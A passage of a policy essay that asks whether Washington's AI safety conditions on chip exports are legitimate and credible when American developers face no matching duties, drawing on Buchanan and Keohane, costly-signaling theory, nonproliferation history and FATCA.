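A buyer can accept a fixed list of terms without accepting the seller's authority. But recipients of licensed chips need new ones every few years, and Washington can revise its conditions in the meantime, so they are accepting a rule-maker as well as a set of terms. Their consent to the current terms does not cover conditions Washington adds later.

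*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers the most useful standards for judging such a rule-maker. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution is legitimate only if its officials are morally justified in making rules and securing compliance, and the people subject to the rules have reasons to comply even with rules they dislike.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about multilateral bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). An American export office is not one, but it too sets rules for much of the world and penalizes those who break them. Keohane later adapted the standards to places without strong governments, so they can apply beyond their original subject. Buchanan and Keohane also thought that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating them,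 so it would be strange to judge the export office more leniently than the WTO.

For Buchanan and Keohane, a state's consent is not enough to make an institution legitimate. An undemocratic government that violates its citizens' rights is not itself legitimate, so its consent cannot confer legitimacy, which is a problem for any defense that rests on a Gulf monarchy's signature. A weak democracy may sign only because staying out would do it too much harm. They do, however, presume that an institution is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it. A safety condition would therefore have a better claim to legitimacy if countries such as Japan and Germany accepted it and could periodically reconsider.

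They add three substantive criteria. The first, minimal moral acceptability, forbids persistent violations of the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence. A duty to test AI models easily meets this criterion.

The comparative benefit standard is harder to meet. An institution must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better without excessive transition costs. A rule that also covered American developers would reach far more computing power than a condition on foreign recipients alone. US officials could reply that Congress will not pass such a rule, but an administration that was resisting one could hardly call it infeasible.

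The charge applies again under Buchanan and Keohane's criterion of institutional integrity. They question an institution's legitimacy if there is an "egregious disparity" between its conduct and its professed goals or procedures. One of their examples is the IMF in the 1990s, which relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. They also presume that an institution is illegitimate if its practices predictably undermine the goals it uses to justify itself. Washington would invite the same criticism if it said that nobody should train a model above a certain size without permission, but applied the limit only to foreigners.

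Integrity matters to Buchanan and Keohane because a large gap between goals and conduct suggests that officials are untrustworthy or incompetent, and so unlikely to deliver the benefits that would give them a claim to support. This version of the charge does not depend on whether hypocrites lose the standing to blame others. A recipient's consent does not narrow the gap between the officials' goals and their conduct.

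The integrity criterion has limits that help the United States. The disparity has to be egregious, and it isn't for incident reports if California's law counts. The three criteria are also matters of degree. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution without integrity may still be legitimate if it protects basic human rights and the alternatives are worse, so a condition likely to prevent a pandemic could be legitimate despite considerable inconsistency.

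Washington could also satisfy the criterion by openly defending a training ceiling as a way to preserve an American lead, but it could then no longer ask recipients to accept the ceiling for the sake of global safety. The same problem arises if Washington defends the condition as only a term of sale. It would then need no consistent policy at home, but it could not also claim authority as a protector of public safety.

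The last part of the standard is openness, which requires officials to publicly justify their most consequential policies and give outsiders the information they need to criticize them. In Buchanan and Keohane's comparison, an institution that refuses is like a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic look at the car. Safety conditions in unpublished agreements would fail this test whatever they contained.

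### A willing recipient that still objects

Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi can choose between comparable American and Chinese chips. Its lawyers study the American terms, which require federal tests of whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, and the model must pass before the company releases it. The company prefers the American chips, signs, and makes a large profit. A year later, an American competitor releases a similar model after running tests it designed itself, and the Abu Dhabi company protests that the United States exempts its own developers.

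The company cannot claim it was coerced, since it had a good alternative. On Ferguson's view, it has also given up any complaint that the terms were unfair to it. On Wertheimer's view, the terms may still have been worse than a fair market would produce, but that is hard to show when there was a rival supplier. Either way, the company must keep testing, because it promised to do so in return for something valuable, and it was known at the time of signing that its competitor did not have to test.

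The answer would be different if American officials had got the company to sign by falsely saying that the same tests were about to become law in the United States. Ferguson holds that deception invalidates consent if the person would not have consented without it. The seller's conduct can therefore matter even when no written term mentions it, contrary to the last step of the term-of-sale reply.

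Even without deception, one complaint remains. The company agreed to bear the cost of testing its own models, but neither it nor anyone else in Abu Dhabi agreed to bear the risk from American models that had not passed the same tests. Ferguson's argument covers only the wrong that one party to a deal might do to the other, and he accepts that harm to third parties is a separate matter. The company is also a third party, because an American model could harm it. Similarly, the gun dealer's customer has to buy the safe, but if he lives next door, he can still object to the loaded pistol.

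Washington would find this complaint hard to dismiss, because its own reason for the condition was that such models are dangerous without federal tests. The complaint is a good reason to require the same tests in the United States, though it does not entitle the company to skip a test.

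## Whether inconsistency makes the demand less credible

The practical half of premise 4 is that a government with a double standard lacks the credibility to make its demands work. This is a claim about what people believe and do, so evidence can count for or against it. The Abu Dhabi company that signed the American terms has to test its models whether or not it believes Washington's reasons. But a developer that thinks the tests exist to slow it down, rather than to protect people, may do the least that satisfies the inspectors instead of looking hard for dangerous abilities.

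Inconsistency is likely to weaken belief in American motives more than belief in American threats. Recipients of a demand may doubt that Washington cares about safety and still be sure that it will cut off the chips of anyone who disobeys. If they suspect that the real aim is to hold back foreign competitors, they have an extra reason to fear a cutoff, since it would serve that aim.

### What a missing law tells recipients

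Suppose an Emirati official thinks it equally likely that Washington wants a testing condition to prevent a catastrophe and that it wants to slow Gulf developers down. She estimates that the chance of American law not requiring the same tests of American developers is perhaps 40 percent if the motive is safety and 90 percent if it is competition. She then finds that American law contains no such tests. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the safety motive drops from 50 percent to 31 percent (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9)).

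The numbers are invented, but they show that the inference depends on how likely a sincere government would be to get the tests enacted. If she thought Congress was so deadlocked that a sincere government had only a 20 percent chance, her estimate of the probability that the government was sincere would fall only to 47 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.7). A missing statute is poor evidence of bad faith when even a sincere president might have failed to obtain one.

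The president's actions without Congress are better evidence of whether he wants AI developers tested. The Trump administration chose to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which a president who wanted testing did not need to do. The administration could answer that it wanted one national standard, but this would reassure the countries receiving the demand only if that standard included the tests.

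Suspicion about a country's motives can change how people abroad respond to it. Rhee, Crabtree and Horiuchi (2024), in *Perceived Motives of Public Diplomacy Influence Foreign Public Opinion*, showed Americans different accounts of a real Russian donation of medical supplies to the United States early in the COVID-19 pandemic. An account that described the donation as genuine could reduce support for sanctions on Russia, but information suggesting that Russia had political motives cancelled the effect. However, these participants gave up nothing by acting on their suspicion, while a recipient that rejected a safety condition would lose its chips.

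### Domestic law as a costly signal

Any government can say that it cares about safety, so the statement alone is weak evidence that it does. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make such statements believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, usually because voters at home would punish them. Either signal convinces others when it imposes a greater burden than a bluffer would accept. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either one.

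Reiter's *Introduction* (2025) to a book on the subject credits the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who was trying in the 1950s to explain how the United States could credibly threaten war to defend distant interests. The same reasoning applies to a federal law that required American developers to pass the tests Washington wanted abroad:

1. American developers would have to pay for the tests and sometimes delay a release.
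2. A government that only wanted to slow foreign competitors would be reluctant to slow its own companies as well.
3. Recipients who saw it do so would therefore have reason to think that it was worried about safety.
4. A later president who wanted to exempt American companies would need Congress to change the law, and courts could enforce it in the meantime.

The first three steps describe a sunk cost and the last describes tied hands. Slantchev argues that military actions also sink costs and tie hands at the same time, and that treating mobilization only as a sunk cost understates its value as a signal.

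Such a law would be more convincing the more the United States gave up by passing it. If Congress merely required the tests that leading companies already run voluntarily, the law would be fair to the countries receiving the demand, but the United States would give up almost nothing at the outset. The law would still constrain the government a little, because a company could no longer stop testing when that became inconvenient. A limit on domestic training runs would be a far stronger signal because the United States would be giving up more, which also makes Congress much less likely to pass one.

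California's reporting duties show that the state was willing to burden its own companies, but they do not make Washington's demand more credible, because the federal government has tried to get rid of such laws. The September 2026 accord is also weak evidence of federal willingness because it is voluntary, though outsiders can at least check whether the deadlines added in December are met.

A domestic law would also not assure recipients that Washington will keep its terms in place, and its record is poor. It abandoned the diffusion framework's ceilings two days before exporters had to comply, and in July 2026 it dropped security conditions that it had imposed on G42 eight months earlier. A recipient that has watched this might reasonably put off hiring a testing team and wait for the next reversal. This inconsistency over time may well matter more for compliance than the difference between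 American rules at home and abroad.

### Whether powerful states pay for hypocrisy

Political scientists disagree about how much inconsistency harms a country as strong as the United States. In a 2009 article on unipolar power, Martha Finnemore argued that a dominant state needs others to accept its power as legitimate, and that unrestrained hypocrisy destroys this acceptance. But she thought some hypocrisy could be useful. A state that professes an ideal keeps it alive even if it often fails to meet it, and judicious hypocrisy can help the state reconcile its principles with its interests.

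Finnemore later developed the argument with Henry Farrell. Drezner's *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics* quotes their argument that American hypocrisy works well because it is sincere, as most American politicians do not notice the gap between their words and their country's actions. Once politicians can no longer deny the gap, they may have to start practicing what they preach. Drezner thinks the war in Gaza has made the gap harder to deny and American hypocrisy far easier for people elsewhere to point out.

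Stephen Krasner took a less demanding view in his 1999 book, which called sovereignty "organized hypocrisy". For centuries, rulers have professed respect for one another's sovereignty and violated it whenever they had the power and a strong enough interest. No authority above states punishes them, yet the norm has survived. Applied to chips, Krasner's argument implies that G42 would test its models if the chips were worth more to it than the tests cost, and that whether it thought the United States was sincere would hardly affect the decision.

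Krasner's view seems right for a single deal with a buyer that badly wants the product. Finnemore's view is about harm that builds up across many countries over many years, so no single deal would reveal it. Some politicians believe they already face this harm. Fair Observer reports that Emmanuel Macron of France, speaking at the Munich Security Conference, expressed shock at the West's loss of credibility in developing countries. Josep Borrell, then the European Union's top diplomat, said at the same event that Russia's accusations of double standards were powerful. These remarks show that leaders worry about the accusation, but they do not show that any government changed its policy because of it.

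### Experiments on public opinion

When a government answers an accusation from abroad with "you too", political scientists call the reply whataboutism. In August and September 2021, researchers tested its effect on 2,452 American adults. Each participant read two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to an opposition candidate in France. In the other, a foreign government detained refugees in conditions of violence and neglect and planned to deport them. In both stories, the US government condemned the act and threatened punishment.

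The researchers randomly varied the offending country (Russia, Turkey or Germany) and its response, which was "no comment", a denial, or one of three accusations that the United States applied a double standard. Participants then said whether they approved of the American response and whether they supported sanctions. The table gives the change compared with "no comment".

| American conduct that the foreign government cited | Approval of the US response | Support for sanctions |
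|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | 18 points lower | 10 points lower |
| Similar, but from the 1930s to the 1950s | 13 points lower | 9 points lower |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | 7 points lower | No significant change |

The reply worked about as well for Russia as for Germany, so participants seem to have judged the accusation separately from the accuser. The researchers also estimated that nearly a third of the drop in approval came from doubts that American criticism reflected a genuine commitment, a further 12 percent from doubts that the United States was the right country to police others, and 5 percent from a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent. These estimates depend on assumptions about which belief causes which, but they fit the idea that people treat a double standard as evidence of insincerity.

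A second experiment, with 3,200 American adults in January 2022, tested US government replies to the accusation. Dismissing it as a distraction did not help. In the refugee story, pointing to America's wider record of helping refugees reduced the damage to approval by eight points, and admitting the fault while claiming to have addressed it reduced the damage by eleven. In the election story, no reply made a significant difference.

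A recipient who complained about a training limit could cite recent and closely similar American conduct, the most damaging kind. A complaint about incident reports would be weaker, because American officials could point to California's law. But the participants were Americans judging their own government, so the results are mainly evidence of whether voters would support a president who cut off a recipient's chips, and much weaker evidence of what people in Abu Dhabi or Jakarta would think.

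Research on foreign audiences is more limited. NSI (2021), an American research company, reported experiments in Taiwan and southeastern Europe in which hypocrisy by any of the competing great powers made people view that power more negatively. Chow, Levin and Tago have a study under review on how whataboutism affects third countries' views of American foreign policy.

*Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment with foreign publics, which is about distrust in general. Chaudoin and Lim surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey in October 2024. All participants read that Russia had invaded Ukraine. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others read that the International Criminal Court had done so. Everyone then rated how likely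 it was that Russian leaders were guilty, on a 100-point scale.

Chaudoin and Lim expected some people to move away from the accuser's position, and a formula shows why. Let *p* be the probability a person gives to an accusation before hearing it, and *a* the probability that the accuser is right. After the accusation, the probability becomes *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]. Someone who starts at 50 percent moves up to 70 percent if they think the accuser is right 70 percent of the time, and down to 30 percent if they think it is right only 30 percent of the time. If they think the accuser is right half the time, the accusation doesn't change their view, so backlash requires people to believe that the accuser is wrong more often than right.

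The results roughly matched the model's predictions. Among people with below-median trust in the United States, its accusation lowered belief in Russian guilt by 4.4 points for those already inclined to think Russia guilty and by 3.2 points for the rest. Among people with more trust, it had almost no effect. Overall, the American accusation backfired slightly, while the Court's had almost no effect. The American accusation also made participants trust the United States less as a source of information, which would make its next accusation less effective. Chaudoin and Lim advise Washington to send such messages through international organizations.

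Indonesians rated their trust in the United States at 43.9 out of 100 and their trust in the Court at 59.3. Since Indonesia is one of the five countries whose access to chips Washington restricted in November 2026, its public might be skeptical of an American warning about an Indonesian model. But people can distrust the United States because of its wars or tariffs as well as its double standards. The experiment shows the effects of distrust but not how much of that distrust hypocrisy causes.

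All of these studies measure what citizens say about a policy that requires nothing of them, usually a few minutes after reading a short text. Their answers may reveal little about what governments do. In Chaudoin and Lim's sample, Indians and South Africans trusted the United States more than Indonesians and Turks did, yet India and South Africa abstained on the 2022 United Nations resolutions condemning the invasion, while Indonesia and Turkey voted for them. Four countries are too few to prove much, but governments clearly consider more than public opinion. In a monarchy such as the UAE, where a few officials decide what chips to buy and on what terms, public opinion probably matters even less.

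Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, ran a similar experiment that included people closer to those who make such decisions. They surveyed the American public and foreign policy elites from around the world, whom they recruited through LinkedIn. The scenario involved an unnamed government accused of military aggression or human rights abuses. Both groups became less willing to punish the government if it denied the facts or claimed that special circumstances excused it. Attacking the legitimacy of the law had no significant effect.

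Rhetoric can therefore sway diplomats. But Morse and Pratt did not test accusations of hypocrisy. Their finding about attacks on the law suggests that a government facing the US demand would gain little by calling AI safety rules illegitimate in general. It might do better to argue that its own models are no more dangerous than the American models Washington allows.

### What disarmament has done for nonproliferation

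Governments have argued about a similar double standard since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, five nuclear-armed states promised to pursue disarmament, while all other members gave up nuclear weapons. If hypocrisy weakens demands, the nuclear powers' slow progress toward disarmament should have made other states less cooperative.

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, collected the arguments for and against a link between disarmament and nonproliferation and concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for nonproliferation. His summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes two forms of the link. In the direct form, the nuclear powers' conduct leads another state to seek the bomb. In the indirect form, their conduct makes states that don't want the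 bomb less willing to help stop those that do.

Knopf finds the best case for a link in the psychology of fairness. People who feel that someone has broken a bargain with them can react strongly, even against their own interests. He notes that nuclear powers have asked other states to accept stricter inspections without fulfilling their own promises. A state that resents this may withhold its help with enforcement even though it would hate to see its neighbors get nuclear weapons. But much of his case rests on the logical inference that, because the arguments against a link do not hold everywhere, some link probably exists somewhere. This makes a link plausible but does not show how large it is, and he expects it to be modest.

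In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, Kroenig (2016) examined data from 1945 to 2011 and found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. The arsenal's size also did not predict whether states gave others sensitive nuclear help, or how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. In his view, security, economics and other political factors explain these decisions, and American nuclear policy explains little.

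This is the strongest quantitative evidence against premise 4, but it has gaps. Knopf had already pointed out that other states care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the nuclear powers intend to keep them forever, which a warhead count cannot measure. The Security Council is also an odd place to look for the resentment of states without nuclear weapons, since the five nuclear powers hold its permanent seats. Finally, even a real effect would be hard to detect with so few cases. Scheinman (2021) notes that only two states had changed their nuclear status on balance in the previous thirty years, South Africa by giving up its weapons and North Korea by acquiring them.

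Skeptics also cite the Obama years. A former American official wrote in the New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* that colleagues had often told him a firm American commitment to abolishing nuclear weapons would bring proliferation under control. Proliferation had worsened over two decades while the superpowers' arsenals shrank. In the New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”*, he conceded that Obama's policy might have improved the "atmosphere" of meetings on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but saw no change in what governments did. The Non-Aligned Movement had just unanimously endorsed Iran's reading of the treaty.

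The example counts against the idea that other countries will reciprocate rhetoric. It is weaker evidence against the theory of costly signals, because endorsing a distant goal required very little sacrifice from the United States. Knopf thought that Senate ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests would send an especially strong signal, but the Senate has never ratified it.

In 2009, a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress doubted that American nuclear reductions would influence North Korea or Iran, but warned that other nations might not support nonproliferation if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons (Reif 2013). This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence. A government determined to get the bomb will not stop because the United States sets a good example, but governments asked to help with inspections or sanctions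 are freer to refuse.

The treaty's latest review conference, in May 2026, supports neither side clearly. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the five nuclear powers for blocking meaningful new steps on disarmament. However, Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says the conflict over Iran was the main cause of the failure. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. A complaint about one-sided treatment therefore played some part, but it came from a state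 with strong reasons to block the text anyway.

Recipients who accepted safety conditions on chips would get something valuable right away, unlike parties to the treaty, so American hypocrisy would be less likely to stop them from complying. The greater worry for Washington is hypocrisy's indirect effect, because its control of chips depends on foreign suppliers. A safety condition would last only if those suppliers' governments cooperated, and their companies would lose sales whenever a recipient failed to meet it. If these governments thought the rule existed only to protect American developers, they would have good reason to delay.

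### What Washington has said about AI rules

An administration that introduced safety conditions now would have to explain many earlier statements. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes the United States' refusal to sign a statement on AI ethics at the 2025 Paris summit. Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there and warned that restrictions could paralyze a promising technology. The White House's AI Action Plan later complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations".

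The change at the Commerce Department's testing center would make such a demand especially awkward. When the administration renamed the center CAISI in 2025, it also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If Washington had CAISI test G42's models, the office testing them would also be supposed to resist similar rules for American companies abroad. The administration has lobbied against Europe's AI Act as well. Its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress that the United States could not allow discrimination to undermine its competitive advantage in digital technology. Foreign developers could cite his statement when objecting to a one-sided safety condition.

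Kraus notes that the United Kingdom also refused to sign in Paris, and that France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models before Trump's second term. The Biden administration took AI risks more seriously and was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but it too sought exemptions for private companies. Recipients would find few governments with a consistent record, though most of the inconsistent ones are not in a position to set conditions on chips.

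In September 2026, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this set him apart even from Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Four days after her article, the leading American developers signed their voluntary accord.

This record would damage the demand's credibility most if the administration changed course only for foreigners. It could plausibly explain a change that also applied at home, since models such as Mythos can do things that no model could do when Vance spoke in Paris. But new dangers from such models would be a reason to regulate American developers first, because they built the model that revealed those dangers.

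### China's use of the contrast

China gains from American reluctance whatever happens to chip exports. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a Chinese campaign that includes a 2023 global governance initiative, a 2024 plan to help other countries build AI capacity and a 2025 governance action plan. At a United Nations meeting in May 2026, China's vice minister of science and technology promoted the country's role in shaping international frameworks. The campaign has made progress in developing countries, where Beijing presents itself as a provider of public goods while Washington remains wary of multilateral bodies.

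The Eco-Business opinion article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* points out that China already has an extensive framework for regulating AI risks. It says this challenges the view that global governance must begin with rules written by the United States and its allies.

This is largely fair as a comparison of binding national rules. Chinese rules govern what data a developer may train on and what a model may generate, and they require registration and review before a developer offers a service to users. No American federal law does the same for frontier models. But the Chinese rules have a different purpose from the safety conditions discussed here. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that China has so far understood model safety mainly as the security of its regime. For example, a safety benchmark from a government think tank has a category for "sensitive politics" that covers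 territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. They also cite the criticism that China's international engagement has been more performance than substance, though they think it still earns Beijing diplomatic credit.

China's example shows that a government can apply its rules at home and still leave others doubtful about its motives. If Beijing asked a Malaysian developer to register its models, it would be asking for something Chinese developers already do. The company might still wonder whether reviewers were testing the models for dangerous help with pathogens or for political remarks about Taiwan.

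## Reciprocal obligations as an answer

The charge depends on a gap between what Washington asks of recipients and what it requires at home, so the obvious answer is to close that gap. A reciprocal obligation is a duty that the government demanding it also accepts, in the same or an equivalent form. Diplomats use "reciprocal" more loosely, for arrangements that answer different parts of the charge.

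Under identical duties, the same rules bind American and foreign developers. If G42 must pass a federal biological weapons test before it releases a model, OpenAI must pass it too. This would defeat premise 2, the claim that the United States imposes few comparable binding duties on its own developers. Premises 3 and 4 would then not apply, because they depend on a gap between foreign and domestic duties.

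Equivalent duties differ in wording but have the same effect. For example, the United States came to accept some foreign turtle-protection programs as comparable in effectiveness to its own. Such duties also defeat premise 2, but only if they really are equivalent, and the two governments may disagree about who decides whether they are.

In the loosest reciprocal arrangement, Washington does not bind its own developers but gives recipients something else in return, such as more chips or a share of the benefits of American AI. This leaves premise 2 true and answers premise 3 instead, because a recipient that has received something for carrying a burden differs from an American developer that has not. The concession may settle the recipient's own complaint of unfairness. But it does not explain why safety requires tests in Abu Dhabi and not in San Francisco, since giving a recipient something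 in return does not make its models more dangerous.

### The offer to open American reactors

The closest precedent comes from the negotiation of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Under these safeguards, operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check that none is missing. The article does not require members with nuclear weapons to accept safeguards.

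West Germany, Japan and Italy had growing civilian nuclear industries, and they objected. Inspections took operators' time and money, and an inspector might pass one company's methods to another. An American firm competing with a German one for a reactor contract would face neither problem. Countries that gave up the bomb would therefore also accept a commercial handicap that the nuclear-armed countries did not have.

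President Lyndon Johnson answered them on December 2, 1967, in a speech for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer within days.

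The offer took thirteen years to become binding. The United States and the IAEA signed an agreement in November 1977, the Senate approved it in 1980, and it entered into force that December. West Germany and Italy had ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, so all three had accepted their obligations years before the American offer took effect.

The agreement kept Johnson's exclusion and let the United States decide how to apply it. Washington gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities and may add or remove facilities as it sees fit. The IAEA chooses from that list. Under the agreement, the IAEA must also take account of Washington's duty not to discriminate between similar American companies. A further agreement, in force since 2009, widened what the United States has to declare but again let it leave out matters of national security.

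The list has held more than 200 facilities, but the IAEA has inspected only a few of them at a time. In recent years its regular inspections have covered a single site, a plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina. The IAEA has a limited budget and good reason to spend it elsewhere, since safeguards exist to show that a country is not secretly turning civilian material into weapons, and the United States openly has nuclear weapons.

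Johnson's offer therefore answered the objection of principle better than the objection about cost. No American company could promise customers that it would never be inspected, but inspectors visited almost none of them. It is hard to say how far the offer persuaded anyone. West Germany and Japan joined, but they had also won other concessions, including less intrusive inspections that emphasized instruments at selected points in a plant.

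Johnson's willingness to make the offer at all is more relevant to the charge. He accepted that fairness required the United States to carry some of the burden, even though inspecting American reactors would do nothing to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington has less excuse to refuse a similar burden on AI, because most large training runs take place in the United States and the American half of a reciprocal testing duty would be useful in its own right.

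### A promise without a date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, a larger inequality that inspections of civilian plants did not address. As a separate concession, Article VI commits each party to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline, no target for warhead numbers and no penalty. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty includes concluding such negotiations, but it did not say by when.

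A defender of the United States can point out that its stockpile fell from a peak of about 31,000 warheads in 1967, the year of Johnson's offer, to about 3,700 in 2023. A critic can reply that keeping 3,700 warheads is not disarmament, and that most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War rather than any demand from the treaty's other members. The treaty's text is too vague to settle this disagreement. Scholars also dispute whether progress on disarmament makes other states more cooperative, as the studies by Knopf and Kroenig show.

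The two sides' promises also had different timetables. A non-nuclear member had to accept inspections soon after joining, and the IAEA could report it to the United Nations Security Council for a breach. In 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect, the members could have limited its life, which would have given states without weapons a means of pressure, but they extended it indefinitely. A chip recipient that is offered a similar deal, with tests now and American legislation at an early date, would be wise to ask what happens if the legislation never passes.

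### Bank accounts and FATCA

American tax law suggests what could happen. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to find Americans who hid money abroad. Foreign banks must look for and report Americans' accounts. A bank that refuses loses 30 percent of certain payments from the United States, so a $100 dividend on American shares reaches it as $70. As with chips, the United States controlled something that foreign companies could hardly do without.

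Privacy laws in many countries prevented banks from reporting directly to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), so the Treasury negotiated agreements with more than 100 governments. In the most common version, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the information to the IRS. Many of these agreements are reciprocal in form, and the United States sends information back.

The United States sends back less information than it receives. A Portuguese bank reports the balance of an American's account, while an American bank reports the interest it paid to a Portuguese resident but not the balance. In the standard reciprocal text, the US government acknowledges the need for "equivalent levels" of exchange, but it commits only to "advocating and supporting relevant legislation" to reach them, not to securing its passage. The Obama administration asked for that legislation in its budget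 proposals, and Congress did not pass it.

In 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the Common Reporting Standard, which borrowed heavily from the FATCA agreements. More than 100 jurisdictions now exchange account information under it. The United States has never joined, arguing that it already exchanges information under FATCA. The European Parliament complained in 2018 about the lack of reciprocity.

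FATCA is evidence against the view that hypocrisy destroys credibility. Foreign governments signed, and their banks kept complying even after it was clear that Congress would not pass reciprocal rules, because the threat of the 30 percent charge was enough. If Washington attached safety conditions to chips and only promised to match them, most recipients would probably comply as well.

But getting banks to file reports is only part of fighting tax evasion. A Brazilian hiding money can still keep it in the United States, where banks tell Brazil less about the account than banks under the common standard would. One-sided rules helped the United States catch American tax evaders but left the country attractive to foreign ones. A one-sided testing rule for AI would likewise turn the United States into the "compute haven" that Belfield feared other countries might become.

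### Three designs for AI

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a broader bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share nuclear technology for peaceful use. Under O'Keefe's proposal, a group of countries led by the United States and its allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home and sharing its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Members would also commit to preventing nonmembers from undercutting these efforts, chiefly by controlling chips.

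Under the plan, members accept equivalent duties, and countries without frontier developers get a concession rather than only a list of prohibitions. Those countries would then have little reason to complain of a double standard. But this depends on the members' domestic rules. If the United States dropped its own rules while members kept restricting chips, outsiders would face ordinary export controls, despite the plan's peaceful name.

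Belfield works out the domestic half in much more detail. Developers would at first only notify their government before a frontier training run. They would later have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, such as regulators already require of nuclear power plants. Eventually the government might have to approve each run. Other rules would tighten in parallel:

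- Developers would move from describing their security to meeting set levels of it. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company met the third of five levels defined by RAND, a research organization, which is meant to stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees.
- Data centers would move from reporting their size to letting auditors see how much their chips are in use.
- Developers would move from sharing their own test results to outside tests, and regulators could then delay a release.

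The penalty matters as much as the duties. Belfield suggests that governments could also refuse large quantities of chips to domestic developers that reject oversight. A Californian company would then risk the same loss of chips as a Gulf company, instead of a modest fine. This would remove an inequality in penalties that would remain if only the duties matched.

Belfield's International AI Agency would monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, spread access to the technology and its benefits. He does not expect any of this soon, noting that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model for inspections. He also thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because China objects to the chip controls and Western countries fear espionage.

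A fourth institution in the plan would give allies a share of control. The United States, allied democracies and leading companies would pool money and chips for joint frontier training runs. Belfield compares three kinds of project and ranks this one as the most legitimate and least feasible, and corporate projects as the least legitimate and most feasible. Allies could bargain for a place because the United States needs what they have, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make advanced chips. His list of partners does not include the Gulf states. The joint project might therefore keep the countries that supply chips cooperative, but it would do little for the recipients who would face the conditions.

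Belfield wrote in September 2024, when he could describe frontier regulation as "government policy in the USA". President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share safety results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The other half of the plan rests on chip controls, which remain in place and which the Commerce Department extended in November 2026. A package of this kind can lose its domestic rules and keep its foreign restrictions, as its critics would fear, because Washington finds it easier to restrict foreigners than to regulate American companies.

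In 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, laid out a sequence that starts with independent evaluators, moves to American law, and then extends the rules to allies and finally to the world. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his view that Trump's executive order should go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

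The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the main duties in Anthropic's accompanying proposal for the legal stage. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the rules taking effect, each would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it. A federal law like this would close most of the gap in testing. The listed duties do not include a ceiling on training, so a ceiling abroad would still have no counterpart in the United States.

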